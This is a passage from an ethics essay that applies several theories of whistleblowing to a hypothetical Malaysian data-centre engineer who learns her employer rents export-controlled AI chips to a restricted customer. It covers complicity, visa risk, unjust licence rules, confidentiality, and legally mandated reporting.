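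On these facts, she has no duty to report under De George's test, because she can't point to serious harm. The version that TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* presents to engineering students covers harm from an organisation's "product or policy", so a rental could count. But a customer training a model to translate manuals does very little harm.

Suppose instead that she once handled a support request containing test results that showed the customer's model was learning to break into the control systems of power stations. She has a copy of the request, and BIS could put strong pressure on the data centre by cutting it off from American chips. She then meets De George's conditions and ought to report. The customer might move to another data centre, but even a few months' delay could give power companies time to fix the flaws in their systems.

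Davis would probably give her little or no duty on the same facts, because she repaired the chips only before she knew about the customer and no longer works on them. The managers who keep the rental going have a much stronger duty. Her position would be harder to defend if she still looked after the building's power supply, because the electricity would be running the customer's model. American export law probably allows that work, but doing it could still make her complicit.

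On Ceva and Bocchiola's account, she had a duty to raise the matter at work, and she has fulfilled it. The compliance officer has failed in his duty, since checking customers is the purpose of his job. Writing to BIS herself would be an act of individual dissent, which is admirable but optional. One could argue that she has a duty to report because BIS is part of a wider system of accountability for anyone who handles licensed chips. That argument is less convincing in Malaysia, where BIS is a foreign agency.

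The duty of easy rescue is the hardest to apply. If it requires a direct physical encounter, it does not cover people in another country who might lose their electricity. On a broader view of the duty, a professional should send a tip if she can do it safely.

The table shows the verdicts when the customer's model is dangerous and one other fact changes at a time:

| Changed fact | De George | Davis | Ceva and Bocchiola | Easy rescue, on the broader view |
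|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Must report | Little or no duty | Must raise it at work | Must report if it is safe |
| She helped install the chips | Must report | Must report | Must raise it at work | Must report if it is safe |
| She only suspects who the user is | May report | No duty yet | Must ask at work | Should at least ask |
| Her visa depends on her employer | May report | Little or no duty | Must raise it at work, if the channel is safe | No duty |
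| She thinks the licence rule unjust | Must report | Little or no duty | Must raise it at work | Must report if it is safe |

### If she helped install the chips

Having installed the chips doesn't make her report any more useful, so it makes no difference under De George's test, but it changes her position completely under Davis's theory. Because she installed them, the chips will keep training the customer's model even if she now works elsewhere or resigns. Her innocence at the time affects whether anyone should blame her for the installation, but it doesn't excuse staying silent once she knows.

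She might object that her part was too small to matter. Suppose ten technicians each installed 150 of the 1,500 chips. Without hers, the customer would still have 1,350, far above the licensing threshold, and every other technician could say the same. Levine's *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* describes how the philosopher Kutz handles this kind of problem. We normally hold people accountable only for harms they made a difference to, but in a large enough group nobody may have made one. Kutz concludes that members can still be accountable for what their group does. Otherwise ten people could escape blame for an installation that none of them could defend doing alone.

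Gardner (2006), in *Complicity and causality*, is puzzled by the common division of morality into preventing wrongs and staying out of wrongs that will happen anyway. The second aim can certainly lead to self-absorption, if an engineer cares more about her own innocence than about the power stations at risk. But if she installed the chips, she has a reason to act that a stranger lacks, and she can probably also tell the authorities which racks they are in.

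### If she only suspects who the user is

Suppose the engineer has only seen a few Chinese names among the user accounts and heard a rumour about Shanghai. She would then lack the documented evidence that De George requires for a duty. His three conditions for permission do not mention evidence, so a literal reading would allow her to go public on a hunch. That reading isn't sensible, because an innocent customer could lose its computing power and its reputation over a false report. Customers with Chinese staff or owners would be at particular risk, including many that the licence rule does not cover.

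Davis requires the professional's beliefs to be both justified and true, so she may have a duty without being able to tell that she has it. On Ceva and Bocchiola's account, she should ask who the end user is and whether there is a licence. She can ask without accusing anyone, and a compliance officer with the right papers can answer in minutes.

A mistaken report does less harm if she makes it carefully. *A justification of whistleblowing* (2017) argues that disclosures must be informative, truthful and supported by evidence. She could list the accounts she saw and the dates they were active, and keep her conclusions separate. BIS can find out who owns the intermediary, which she cannot. If she is wrong, a confidential report to an agency that can check it also does far less damage than a newspaper article.

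Even careful people will sometimes report an innocent customer, as with the false alarms about chatbot users. That risk is a good reason to require stronger evidence for more damaging reports, but it does not justify ignoring clear evidence, because silence can also harm innocent people.

### If her visa depends on her employer

Suppose the engineer comes from the Philippines and may stay in Malaysia only while this data centre employs her. If it dismisses her, she may have to leave the country and take her children out of school. The danger to the power stations is the same, but her personal risk is much greater. Under the version of De George's test that weighs this risk against the chance of success, she is allowed to report but doesn't have to. A Malaysian colleague with the same evidence and some savings might still have a duty to report.

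Reporting can bring severe harm even to employees who don't depend on a visa. Boisjoly was officially in charge of coordinating the redesign of the seals, but he found out that a senior executive had ordered the company to keep him away from NASA. He went on extended sick leave in July 1986, and from January 1987 he received disability pay of 60 percent of his former salary. McDonald, who had been running the booster project, lost most of his staff, as the Los Angeles Times' *Punishing the Whistle-Blowers* described at the time. Thiokol denied punishing either man and called the changes a reorganisation. More than half of the well-known whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation.

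Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether risks like these make reporting supererogatory, or good but beyond the call of duty. They often do for someone who merely happened to see the evidence. Davis's driver has less of an excuse, since he may not leave an injured person in the road just to get to an important meeting. If the engineer had installed the chips, she would likewise have to accept a greater loss than a bystander would, though perhaps not the loss of her home.

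Davis's condition of voluntary membership may also weaken the case that she has a duty to report. Most employees can resign if they object to what their employer does, but if she resigned, she would lose her right to live in Malaysia. She chose the job, so her membership is still voluntary, but less so than her colleagues', and it would be harsh to treat her staying as agreement.

On Ceva and Bocchiola's account, her duty comes with the job, and her teammates have it too. But her employer has not given her a workable way to hold anyone accountable if it can have her sent home for asking a question. She might ask a colleague with more secure status to report what they both know. This is not cowardly if the colleague agrees, because the authorities still get the information and the person reporting it risks less.

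### If she thinks the licence rule unjust

De George's test depends on harm, and a tool built to attack power stations would do the same harm if no licence rule existed. As long as the customer is building such a tool, it makes little difference if the engineer thinks the United States should not decide whom a Malaysian company may serve.

Her opinion matters much more if the customer is training a model to translate manuals, because the only possible wrong is then breaking the rule itself, which is not obviously a serious wrong. Murder would be wrong even if no law forbade it, but renting out a 758th H100 is unlawful only because an agency chose a threshold that permits 757.

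There are still reasons to obey such a rule. A government may need a fixed threshold because nobody can judge each customer's intentions, just as a speed limit is useful even though some drivers could safely go faster. The data centre also chose to buy American chips, knowing that American law restricted their use. Competitors that turned away restricted customers lost money by obeying the rule, and it is unfair for the data centre to profit from their restraint.

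These reasons apply to the company more than to the engineer. She didn't buy the chips or share in the profits. If citizens have a civic duty to report crime, they presumably owe it to a state that represents them, and she has no vote in American elections. BIS also changed its position on whether its rules covered rented computing power, so even a law-abiding person could regard the rule as regulatory policy with little moral weight.

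On balance, if a breach of the licence rule involves no deceit or dangerous use, she has at most a weak reason to report it. Deceit would strengthen that reason. If the compliance officer lied to BIS about the customer, he wronged the people who relied on his statement, even if the rule is a bad one. If he asked her to prepare the false customer list, Davis's theory would apply to the lie even if she thought the rental harmless.

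An employee who sincerely believes a rule is unjust may still have a duty to speak up when her company breaks it. On Davis's theory, she has a duty only if she believes her organisation is doing serious wrong, so she escapes it if she has talked herself into thinking otherwise. People whose salaries depend on a customer can easily convince themselves that the rule against serving it is foolish. On Ceva and Bocchiola's account, she should raise the breach at work even if she wants the rule repealed, because the company has to account for how it uses the chips. She can also argue openly against the rule.

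### Loyalty and confidentiality

Reporting can wrong an employer even when it is justified. The Ethics Centre's *Corporate whistleblowing* notes that a whistleblower breaks a promise of confidentiality and may be disloyal to colleagues who could lose their jobs. If BIS cuts the data centre off from American chips, cleaners and electricians there may suffer for a rental they knew nothing about.

Loyalty to those colleagues is a good reason to go to the company first, because the firm can then stop the rental and disclose the violation itself. It is a much weaker reason to let the rental continue, since every extra month increases the risk to everyone's job. After Boisjoly gave his memos to the commission, a Thiokol executive scolded him for airing the company's dirty laundry. He replied that he had only tried to restore the truth. He also kept helping to improve the seals, which was arguably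 more loyal than protecting the managers' version of events.

The promise of confidentiality has more weight when the information is personal. *Confidentiality and its limits*, a chapter in a professional ethics textbook, would let a professional break confidentiality only if the harm is major, credible, clear and imminent. The attack on power stations is major, but it may be months away. A strict reading of this test would keep the engineer silent until it was too late for BIS to do anything useful.

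That test is better suited to doctors and therapists than to data centres. According to the same chapter, organisations have a weaker claim to secrecy than individuals have to privacy. A patient tells a doctor about his illness because he needs treatment, but a company that hides its ownership behind an intermediary has not confided in anyone. A promise to keep business secrets also can't reasonably cover helping to conceal serious wrongdoing. The engineer should still give BIS only what it needs: the customer's name, the number of chips, the dates and the support request.

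### Whether the law should enforce the duty

Even if the engineer has a moral duty to report, it does not follow that a government should punish her for staying silent. *Risky Rescues and the Duty to Blow the Whistle* (Vandekerckhove and Tsahuridu, 2010) argues that a moral duty to blow the whistle may be defensible but that writing one into law is not feasible. Whether she was wrong to stay silent depends on her evidence, her past work and what she stands to lose. A statute can allow for some of this by excusing silence when reporting would be dangerous, as the Massachusetts law on violent crime does, but a court would find it difficult to judge how much risk a worker on a visa should have accepted.

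*Confidentiality and its limits* gives further objections to laws that require professionals to report. These laws often make people break confidences on circumstantial evidence, when the threat is neither clear nor imminent, and they replace professional judgment with a legal obligation. One result is that British bankers file reports to protect themselves.

A legal duty would make the engineer's report seem less disloyal, since her colleagues would have the same duty. But it would not stop her employer from dismissing her.

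It would be unfair to punish an employee for not reporting when the government could have prevented much of the harm she would suffer for it and chose not to. British Columbia avoided this by forbidding reprisals in the same act that requires engineers to report dangerous colleagues. The United States could not easily do the same for someone working in Malaysia on a visa, because it has little power to get her job back or extend her visa. If Congress required her to report anyway, she would have to risk either deportation from Malaysia or an American penalty for staying silent.
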